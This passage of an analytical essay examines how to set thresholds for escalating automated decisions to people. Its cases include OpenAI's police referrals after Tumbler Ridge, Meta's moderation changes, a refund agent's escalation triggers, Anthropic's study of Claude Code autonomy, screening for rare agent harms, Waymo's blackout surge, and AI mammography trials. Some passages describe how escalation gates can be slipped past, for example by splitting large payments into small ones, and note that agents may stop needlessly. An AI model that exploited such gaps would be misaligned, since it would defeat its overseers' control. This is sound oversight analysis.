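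Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April and many more in September, when the government of British Columbia also sued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had by then apologised publicly for not telling the police. The plaintiffs' main claims are still allegations, and OpenAI disputes them:

| Question | What the plaintiffs allege | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the review find? | Reviewers thought the threat was credible and recommended telling the police | The case didn't meet the threshold for a referral |
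| Who decided? | Leaders overruled the reviewers, and the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer | Lehane had no part in the original decision, and investigators don't report to him |
| Why? | To protect the company's reputation | It is untrue that the people making these decisions don't prioritise safety |
| Did OpenAI have a duty to warn? | Yes, like a psychotherapist whose patient makes a threat | No, because neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist |

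The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) quotes the denials about Lehane and about safety from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) describes the November filing in which OpenAI made the argument about psychotherapists and asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits filed by then. OpenAI also argued that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages in the account mentioned the school. Mother Jones reports that she discussed schools as possible targets, which could be true even if she never named her own school.

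Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* reports the claim in British Columbia's complaint that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack. It might have, but nobody knows what the police would have done with the messages. Nobody can tell from this case alone where the threshold should have been, either, because that depends on how many other people wrote similar things and hurt nobody. Suppose OpenAI closed 1,000 such accounts in a year and one of the users went on to attack a school. Referring them all to the police would be worth it if an attack is more than 999 times as bad as a needless referral. If the police would stop only one attack in four, an attack would have to be about 4,000 times as bad. Plenty of people would accept 999 or even 4,000 needless referrals to save eight lives. But OpenAI hasn't published the number of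 accounts, so outsiders can't work out the real figure.

### What the referrals have cost

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or how many conversations they came from. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027. Until then, the number of referrals could reflect a threshold that is well chosen, far too high or far too low.

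The number is small next to the 126,597 reports of child sexual exploitation that OpenAI made in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material when they become aware of it, so they have much less discretion in those cases.

One of the violence referrals led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer who had told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son. MDZ's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo*, which republishes a BBC report, says the police held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. They haven't charged him. An officer said that what they found at his home confirmed OpenAI's information, but the farmer's lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. OpenAI gave the police his messages but not ChatGPT's replies, which makes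 it harder to tell whether he or ChatGPT was leading the conversation.

The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have led to a man spending two months in custody over a fantasy. If he never hurts anyone, either could still be true, so even a complete record of outcomes wouldn't separate all the false alarms from the successes.

Some false alarms are clearer. In 2022 the New York Times reported on a father who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's system flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed his account. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

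Fear of a referral can also do harm, because people with violent thoughts may stop talking about them. Some evidence comes from psychotherapy. After a California court ruled in 1976 that psychotherapists must protect people whom their patients threaten, many US states adopted a duty to warn. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients kept quiet or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and it can't fully control for the many differences between states. A chatbot also isn't a therapist, and it may be a worse listener for someone planning violence. But if even part of the effect is real, a low threshold for referrals could cause some of the deaths it is meant to prevent.

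Companies also worry about overloading the police. A YouTube executive told a British public inquiry that police would be "inundated" if the site referred all the hate speech it removes (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). That is a good argument against referring everything, but it has little bearing on whether to refer a few hundred more of the worst cases.

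### Meta moves the other way

In January 2025 Meta decided that it was removing too much content by mistake. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Facebook and Instagram had been removing millions of items a day, and that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. Meta would therefore require much more confidence before its systems took content down. The systems would still search for terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and other serious violations, but for less serious ones Meta would usually wait for a user to complain. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result.

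Kaplan didn't publish the thresholds, but hypothetical figures show how large such a change can be. Raising a threshold from 70% to 95% means treating a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a missed violation, up from 2.3 times.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, said in April 2025 that the company had announced the changes hastily and hadn't shown whether it had first studied their effect on human rights. The Board also worried about uneven effects across the world, particularly in countries in crisis. Waiting for complaints has another weakness, because members of a hateful group are unlikely to report each other.

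In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said it had made about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to about 0.09%, and bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. These are small shares of a very large number of views. Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its efforts to avoid mistakes.

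The halving of mistakes is less impressive than it sounds, since a company that removes fewer posts will remove fewer by mistake even if its judgement is no better. In its report for the third quarter, Meta estimated that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. About one in ten could still be wrong, which is at the low end of Kaplan's original estimate. The figures all come from Meta, and they don't isolate the effect of the thresholds because Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct at the same time.

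Meta's decision is consistent with OpenAI's, because failing to prevent a massacre is much worse than leaving an insult up for a day. It makes sense to require more confidence before deleting an insult and less before reporting a threat.

### Who should choose?

In both cases, a company decided how to weigh one kind of error against the other. Companies have the data and can change a threshold quickly. But they respond mostly to the consequences they bear themselves, which can change even when public preferences haven't. A missed threat used to cost an AI company very little, but after 41 lawsuits it looks expensive, while a needless referral mostly burdens other people. If the courts find a duty to warn, OpenAI may well start referring too many people.

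Canadian and US law left OpenAI a good deal of freedom. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the privacy policy that covered Van Rootselaar allowed the company to share her data with the authorities to protect the public, but didn't require it to.

Experts can reduce the uncertainty. A psychologist may know how often a given kind of talk leads to violence, and a police officer may know what usually happens after a referral. Neither is an expert on how many innocent people the police should visit to prevent one murder. The choice of experts can also bias the answer. O'Leary's letter says that mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts helped to refine the referral criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also includes civil liberties experts among those who guide the company's safety work in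 general. They are probably the most likely to speak up for people who get a needless visit.

Legislatures have a better claim to decide how to weigh one kind of error against the other, and some have begun to. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is only "likely to take place". It isn't clear how far this covers private conversations with a chatbot, and the wording leaves each company to decide how much suspicion is enough. Governments also have an incentive to favour reporting, because voters will blame a minister for an attack that a referral might have stopped but can't see the people who stopped asking for help for fear of being reported.

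The people affected should have a say, but they want different things. Parents in Tumbler Ridge would presumably choose a low threshold now, and the Brazilian farmer a high one. It would be fairer to ask people before they know which position they will be in, and to show them how many needless referrals they would be accepting to stop one attack and which groups would receive most of them.

A legislature could use the answers to set a range for the exchange rate, and leave companies to estimate the probabilities and choose a threshold within it. The labels and categories also involve choices, so an independent body would need to see them as well as the final numbers. It should also read a sample of the cases that companies decided not to refer, because Van Rootselaar's case was one of these in June 2025.

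## Which cases should go to a person, and how?

Once someone has decided how bad each kind of error is, the shop needs rules for choosing which claims a person should see, and a way to get those claims to her while she can still act on them. The agent's confidence threshold is one such rule. Five others are common, and each misses some cases that a person should see.

| Trigger for escalation | Example at the shop | What gets past it |
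|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent is only 90% sure about a $200 claim | Mistakes that the agent is sure about |
| High stakes | The refund is over $1,000 | Small mistakes that the agent repeats thousands of times |
| Irreversibility | The agent is about to delete a customer's account | Harm that somebody could undo but nobody notices in time |
| Action outside granted authority | The agent may pay up to $500 and wants to pay $800 | Bad decisions within the limit, and large payments split into small ones |
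| Unfamiliar case | The claim is for a product the shop has only just started selling | New kinds of fraud that look like ordinary claims |
| Category reserved for people | The customer says the product injured her | Cases that the agent puts in the wrong category |

A rule that sends only low-confidence cases to a person can miss dangerous mistakes. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because they kept driving into construction zones. In June, Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars after its software failed to recognise such zones. Software that doesn't recognise a closed lane may still give a high confidence score to driving into it, in which case the rule won't bring in a person.

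Ordinary software can check the size of a refund, the type of command and the agent's spending limit, because none of these depends on how sure the agent is. Someone still has to choose sensible limits. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers should decide how much autonomy an agent gets, instead of letting it grow automatically with the agent's abilities. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time. Under this approach, good results in one class don't count as evidence about another, and some actions always need approval. For example, an agent that has issued 10,000 correct refunds would still need permission to close a customer's account.

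Reserving a category of cases for people can make sense even if the agent would decide them just as well. An injured customer, for example, should hear from somebody who can answer for the shop. But if the agent does the sorting, it may miss cases that belong in the category. If a customer writes that her lamp "bit" her, the agent may not recognize a possible electric shock and may issue an automatic refund, so nobody will ask about the wiring.

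Designers usually combine several triggers for sending a case to a person. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) describes software that rewrites medication instructions in plain language for patients, including people with cognitive disabilities. A draft goes to a human reviewer if it is too hard to read, contradicts the patient's medication record on the dose or timing, or lacks a safety warning. Checking against the record is especially useful because it can catch errors that the model is confident about. The researchers have built the system but haven't reported any tests with users.

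Every added trigger also adds cases. Six unrelated triggers that each escalate 5% of claims would together escalate about 26%.

### When the agent stops and when the user steps in

An agent can also decide for itself to stop and ask, and a person watching can interrupt it without any rule. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how often each happens, reprinted in The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

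The researchers followed whole sessions of Claude Code, so they could see when the agent stopped and when the user interrupted it. They also sampled 998,481 single actions, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. Claude graded these actions, for example by scoring their risk from 1 to 10.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions.

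Anthropic's interpretation, that people stop approving every step and watch for trouble instead, is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users watch closely. If an agent does more in a turn when nobody has to approve its actions, each turn contains more that a user might want to interrupt. Experienced users also didn't interrupt about 91% of turns, and the study doesn't show how many of those contained a mistake they should have caught. The Decoder interpreted the same figures less favorably, stressing that experienced users give the agent more freedom without stepping in much more. Approving every step has its own problem, though, because people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for automating some permission checks.

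Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it. According to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), it made 35% of its stops to offer the user a choice between approaches. Those are questions about what the user wants, so frequent stops aren't good evidence that an agent will stop before doing something dangerous. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

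A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions taken by the customers' agents. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, perhaps because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

All these data come from one company, Anthropic, and its own model did much of the grading. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. It also couldn't link its customers' actions into sessions, so it would have missed a series of harmless-looking steps that together caused harm.

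### Finding rare harms

Only 0.8% of actions by the customers' agents seemed irreversible. Sending all of these to a person would mean about 8,000 escalations per million actions. Most would probably be harmless, since emailing a customer counts as irreversible.

When harm is rare, even a fairly accurate detector that looks for it directly can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 actions are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 actions, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. This happens because there are about 10,000 harmless actions for every harmful one. For half of its flags to be real, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%.

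The usual response is two-stage screening. A cheap detector checks everything, and a slower, better check, such as a stronger model that reads the full record, examines only the flagged actions. People see whatever is left. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the harmful actions it sees and 2% of the harmless ones, and a reviewer gets through 12 cases an hour:

| Screening | Harmful actions that reach people | Harmless actions that reach people | Share that are harmful | Hours of review |
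|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
| Detector, then second check | 81 | 200 | 29% | 23 |
| More sensitive detector, then second check | 88 | 1,000 | 8% | 91 |

The second check can't recover a harmful action that the detector missed, which is a reason to make the detector more sensitive. In the last row, the detector catches 98% of harmful actions but has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The second check then has to examine about 50,000 actions instead of 10,000, and people spend another 67 hours finding about seven more harmful actions. The roughly nine hours for each additional harmful action are worth spending if the harm is a deleted customer database, but not if it is a rude email.

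These figures probably overstate the second check's accuracy. It receives only the harmless actions that the detector flagged, which will be harder to clear than ordinary ones. If both checks rely on the same clues, they will also make many of the same mistakes. Random audits work well for common errors but would rarely find what the detector missed. With ten harmful actions left among 990,000 unflagged ones, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

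### Queues and surges

Even a good screening system can send people more cases than they can handle. Five reviewers who each decide 12 cases an hour can clear 60 an hour. They keep up when 50 cases arrive each hour, but if arrivals rise to 90, the backlog grows by 30 an hour and reaches 90 cases after three hours. When arrivals drop back to 50, the reviewers have time for only ten extra cases an hour, so they need nine hours to clear the backlog.

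Having enough reviewers on average doesn't guarantee short waits either, because cases arrive in clumps and some take longer than others. In the standard queueing model, which treats arrival times and review times as random, the average wait for these five reviewers is about 4 minutes when 50 cases arrive an hour. At 58 an hour, it is about 28 minutes, even though the reviewers can clear 60. Keeping waits short therefore means paying for reviewers who are sometimes idle.

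Delays can also create more work. Jarmak warns that unlimited automatic retries increase the load when a system has the least spare capacity. Similarly, a customer who gets no reply may send the same complaint three times.

During a surge, the manager can have reviewers take the most serious cases first, or lower the threshold so that the agent decides more low-value claims alone. She should also check whether the cases have a common cause. If a courier's website has gone down and the agent can't confirm any deliveries, 300 escalations may need only one decision.

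### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo faced a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The remote assistant is a person who advises the car but doesn't drive it.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic lights failed at around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal. Answers took longer to arrive, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

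Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. The company logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car was classed as needing outside help, although it says some of these were due to ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

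The failures were a small share of the total but had serious effects. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and spent most of their time on the line on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Reports of stranded cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service, because the company still had to clear its cars off the road.

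Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. That seems fair. Requesting confirmation is sensible when one car meets one broken light, but a power cut makes many cars send requests at once. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If all 829 cars had sent one request at the same moment, and 70 assistants had spent a minute on each, the last car would have waited about twelve minutes.

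The cars could also block each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that somebody might have to move particular cars first to clear a jam, which is difficult if the company handles every car as a separate case.

Waymo mainly changed how it handles the common cause of the requests. It can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. One decision about a district can replace hundreds about individual junctions, though a wrong decision would affect every car there. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals spike. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had also given hotline staff more training and set up a triage system for operational problems.

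The company was slower to share information. The commission asked how many cars had stopped, for how long and why, how this had affected emergency services, and what Waymo had done to prevent a repeat. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo gave the number of stops, but not how long they lasted. At the March hearing, it wouldn't say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

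San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of a robotaxi company's fleet, access to data about stoppages, and joint exercises with city agencies. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for federal rules on backup remote staff (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Senator Markey's office investigated remote assistance at seven companies and found that each decided for itself how much connection delay was safe.

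California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles in April. Companies must respond to emergency services' calls within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can issue electronic orders to keep cars out of an area (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new autonomous vehicle regulations*).

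Three days later, robotaxis stalled in the crowds at the city's Fourth of July fireworks. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours because tow trucks couldn't get through. The 30-second rule covers the time dispatchers spend on hold, not the time it takes to remove a car. The mayor asked the state to make companies prove through testing that their cars can handle large events. Maxwell's (2026) *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* reports that the commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area in August.

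### What a good handover contains

A reviewer can decide faster, and usually better, if a case arrives with all the information she needs. Waymo's remote assistants get live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the car's sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. The shop's reviewer needs comparable information for each claim. Suppose a customer wants a $1,200 refund for a sofa with a broken leg, and the agent needs approval to pay more than $500.

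| Part of the handover | A poor version | A better version |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | The customer's whole account | The refund only, so that her other orders still ship |
| Evidence | The agent's summary | Her message and photographs, the courier's record, the policy clause, and a list of what the agent couldn't check |
| Question | "Please review" | "Did the leg break before delivery?" |
| Options | Approve or reject | Refund, repair, refuse with a reason, ask for more evidence, or pass to the senior reviewer |
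| Recipient | A shared inbox | A named furniture reviewer who may approve $1,200, and a deputy |
| Deadline | "Urgent" | 4 p.m. tomorrow, because the shop has promised the customer an answer by then |
| If nobody answers | Nothing specified | The claim goes to the deputy, and the customer hears that it is late |

A narrow question saves time, but it can hide the real problem. If the sofa in the photographs isn't one the shop sells, the reviewer needs a way to report that, even though the agent asked only about the leg.

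The reviewer's answer must also determine whether the action goes ahead. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that stops the rejected action. The shop can test its gate by having the reviewer refuse an invented claim and then checking that no money leaves the account. Her approval should cover only the claim she saw, so if the customer later raises the amount to $1,900, the agent has to ask her again.

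The system proposed by Jerry and colleagues records which signals triggered a review, which passages they concerned and who is responsible for resolving the case. The policy writer can also use this log to improve the triggers. If reviewers approve 98% of the claims that one trigger escalates, she should check whether the remaining 2% justify reviewing them all.

### When nobody answers

A deadline is useful only if the system has something to do when it passes. The agent can keep waiting, refuse, or go ahead.

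Waiting is best when an action is irreversible and delay does little harm. An agent about to delete an old database should wait all weekend for a person's approval if necessary. But Waymo's cars also waited by default at junctions where the traffic lights were out, and the delay itself caused harm.

Refusing by default suits a suspicious payment, because the customer can usually pay another way. Unlike waiting, it gives the customer an answer, but it can be unfair to someone with a valid claim who doesn't know that nobody read it. Going ahead suits cheap, reversible actions, such as sending a replacement lampshade. It's a bad default for large payments, because a fraudster who learns that the shop pays unanswered claims after 48 hours can flood the queue with false ones.

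Often the agent can take a smaller step that is safe enough. During the power cut, for example, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park. The agent can also keep working on the question while it waits for an answer. Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve most of their requests before a person responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*.

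The length of the queue should affect how long the agent waits for a review. Suppose the agent is 85% sure that a $200 claim is valid. Paying immediately has an expected cost of $30, and a review costs $9 by the earlier calculation. If each day of delay costs another $5 in lost goodwill, waiting is worthwhile if the review will come within about four days. The agent should count only the time still to wait, because it can't recover the days already lost. If the queue is two weeks long, the agent should pay on the first day instead of making the customer wait until a deadline expires.

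The default also affects how much the shop loses by employing too few reviewers. If the agent refuses unanswered claims, the shop saves on both wages and refunds, while its customers bear the cost. If the agent pays those claims, the shop bears more of the cost and has a reason to hire. The manager should report unanswered claims separately from those that reviewers decided, or an overloaded team will appear to have considered every claim carefully.

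## Does sharing cases by threshold work in breast cancer screening?

Breast cancer screening is a good test of whether a threshold can be used to decide how much human attention a case gets. Several programmes have used an AI's score to choose how many people look at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Researchers then follow the women for years, so they can count many of the cancers that screening missed, whereas the refund shop may never hear about a payment it shouldn't have made.

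### Two readers and a meeting

Outside the United States, two trained readers usually examine each mammogram. European guidelines recommend this double reading because it catches more cancers, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. However, several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it easily.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in Germany. The two readers work independently. If either finds a mammogram suspicious, both discuss it at a consensus conference with a head radiologist. If the suspicion remains, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound. Of every 1,000 women in the study, about 118 had a mammogram that went to a conference, 42 came back for tests, and 6 had cancer.

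The conference, a routine form of adjudication, spares most of those 118 women a needless recall, but adjudicators also make mistakes. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had pairs of readers rule again on old mammograms from two London centres, where staff call this step arbitration. The new rulings would have dismissed about 7% of the 352 cancers the centres had caught at the time. The readers may have been less cautious because no patient's care depended on their rulings.

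Double reading also misses many cancers before any meeting. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that German screening detected only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016.

### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the second group, the AI marked suspicious spots and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

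Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, the closest measure screening has of missed cancers. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a clear screening result and before the next round is due.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
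|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who avoided a recall) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled, among the first 80,033 | 2.2% | 2.0% |

AI support also cut radiologists' screen readings by 44%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews all three of the trial's reports. If every mammogram was read either once or twice, about one woman in eight screened with AI support had a second reader.

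MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most a set amount worse than the old one. The researchers allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, or about one extra for every 2,800 women. AI support saves around 2,500 readings in a group of that size, so setting the margin meant judging how much saved work could justify a late diagnosis. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI support narrowly passed.

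The trial recorded 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced this as "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference could easily be chance. The trial gives much better evidence that AI support found more cancers at screening, with far less reading and no more false alarms.

It can't show how much of this came from the threshold, because the AI also marked the images. Removing the second reader might have caused some cancers to be missed, while the marks helped readers find a larger number. A hospital that copied the scoring rule without the marks might get worse results.

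### The German study

The PRAIM study by Eisemann and colleagues covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use a viewer whose AI had two thresholds.

The software labelled the least suspicious 57% of mammograms "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prepared a "safety net". The radiologist first read the mammogram without help, and if she saw nothing suspicious, an alert showed her where to look again. She could accept or reject the suggestion. The software gave no opinion on the remaining mammograms.

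Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and the study's first results can't show how many of those women had cancer.

They also recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose mammograms had a "normal" label, and found 20 cancers. Reading a mammogram with this label took 39 seconds on average, so reading all 154,891 twice takes about 170 hours for each cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these mammograms, the AI group would still have had a detection rate 16.7% higher than the control group's, and 15% fewer recalls. But the AI would then have acted alone on more than half of all mammograms, and neither study tried that on patients.

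PRAIM's main results depend heavily on a statistical correction:

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalls were about the same in both groups. Before correction, the AI group had 16% more recalls.

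The correction was necessary because nobody had randomised the mammograms. Some radiologists read the ones labelled "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software had a better zoom, and cases were easier to discuss at the conference if everyone had used the same viewer. The control group therefore got more of the difficult mammograms.

To correct for this, the researchers estimated how likely readers were to use the AI on each mammogram, given the mammogram's label, and gave most weight to mammograms where readers were about as likely to use it as not. As a check, they ran the same analysis with a made-up intervention in place of the AI, and the effect almost vanished, as it should.

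This is careful work, but it can correct only for differences that the data record. A mammogram counted towards the AI group if a radiologist submitted her report from the AI viewer. If some radiologists opened a mammogram there, saw something worrying and switched to another viewer, suspicious cases would have moved into the control group, even among mammograms with the same label. That would make AI look worse at finding cancers and better at avoiding recalls than it was. Vara, the company that sells the software, also employed some of the researchers. MASAI deserves more weight despite being smaller, because its randomisation prevented radiologists from choosing the group.

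### CoDoC and later studies

A hospital could also use past cases to set its thresholds. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes CoDoC, a Google system that applies the deferral rule to an existing medical AI without changing the AI itself. CoDoC needs a few hundred old cases, each with the AI's confidence score, a clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. It uses them to find the scores at which the AI is right more often than clinicians. It typically accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high, and defers to a clinician in between.

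On old British mammograms, CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers. In a simulation, clinicians had to read two-thirds fewer cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil called the work theoretical. Clinicians' past opinions can't show how they will read mammograms once they know that the AI has already handled the easy cases.

The large studies since then have used simpler rules. MASAI and PRAIM had fixed thresholds, and in two Google-backed studies from 2026, AI replaced the second reader. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) calculated from old mammograms that replacing the second reader would raise detection by about 18% before arbitration. When Warren and colleagues had people arbitrate, detection was only slightly higher with AI (7.8 per 1,000 women) than without it (7.6).

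The AI had flagged many cancers that went undiagnosed at the time. Before arbitration, the AI or the first reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that doctors later diagnosed between screens or at the next round, while two human readers had flagged about one in seven. After arbitration, both shares fell below one in ten. The arbitrators had overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI.

The adjudicators had some reason to dismiss these cases. Experts could check the location of the cancer in 84 of them, and in 36 the AI had marked the wrong place, so further tests might have found nothing. In 24 others, it had marked only the right place. Arbitration also prevented around 33 needless recalls for every cancer it dismissed. The AI's extra alarms are of little use if adjudicators can't tell which are correct.

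The AI halved the number of screen readings, but adjudicators had 53% more arbitrations to decide. Warren and colleagues estimated that total reading time would still fall by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading.

### Would the extra cancers have done any harm?

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery that doesn't benefit her.

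MASAI gives some reason to worry that AI support leads to the detection of harmless cancers. Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have surfaced within two years. The rise in sensitivity doesn't resolve this worry, because finding harmless cancers at screening also raises sensitivity.

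In PRAIM, 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer fell from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* replies that most of MASAI's extra cancers were small, invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. Doctors do want to find these cancers early, but some small invasive cancers are harmless too. The next screening round would be a better test, because if AI support found cancers early, fewer should be left to find in that group. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Kristina Lång, who led the trial, called for studies of later rounds. None of MASAI's three reports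 measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Will it work with other readers and other patients?

A radiologist who reads alone with an AI may rely on it too much. PRAIM's radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled "normal" and 30 seconds on those without a label. Some of the difference is sensible, because the mammograms labelled "normal" were easier. But Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the label may reduce recalls through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. Wrong AI advice has misled radiologists in experiments.

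The safety net partly addresses this worry, because the radiologist commits to her own reading before she sees the alert. MASAI provides more general evidence, because many cancers missed through reliance on the AI would have appeared in the interval-cancer count, which didn't rise. That result covers only the trial period, though. PRAIM's radiologists were still learning to use the software, and people may check less after five years with a system that is nearly always right.

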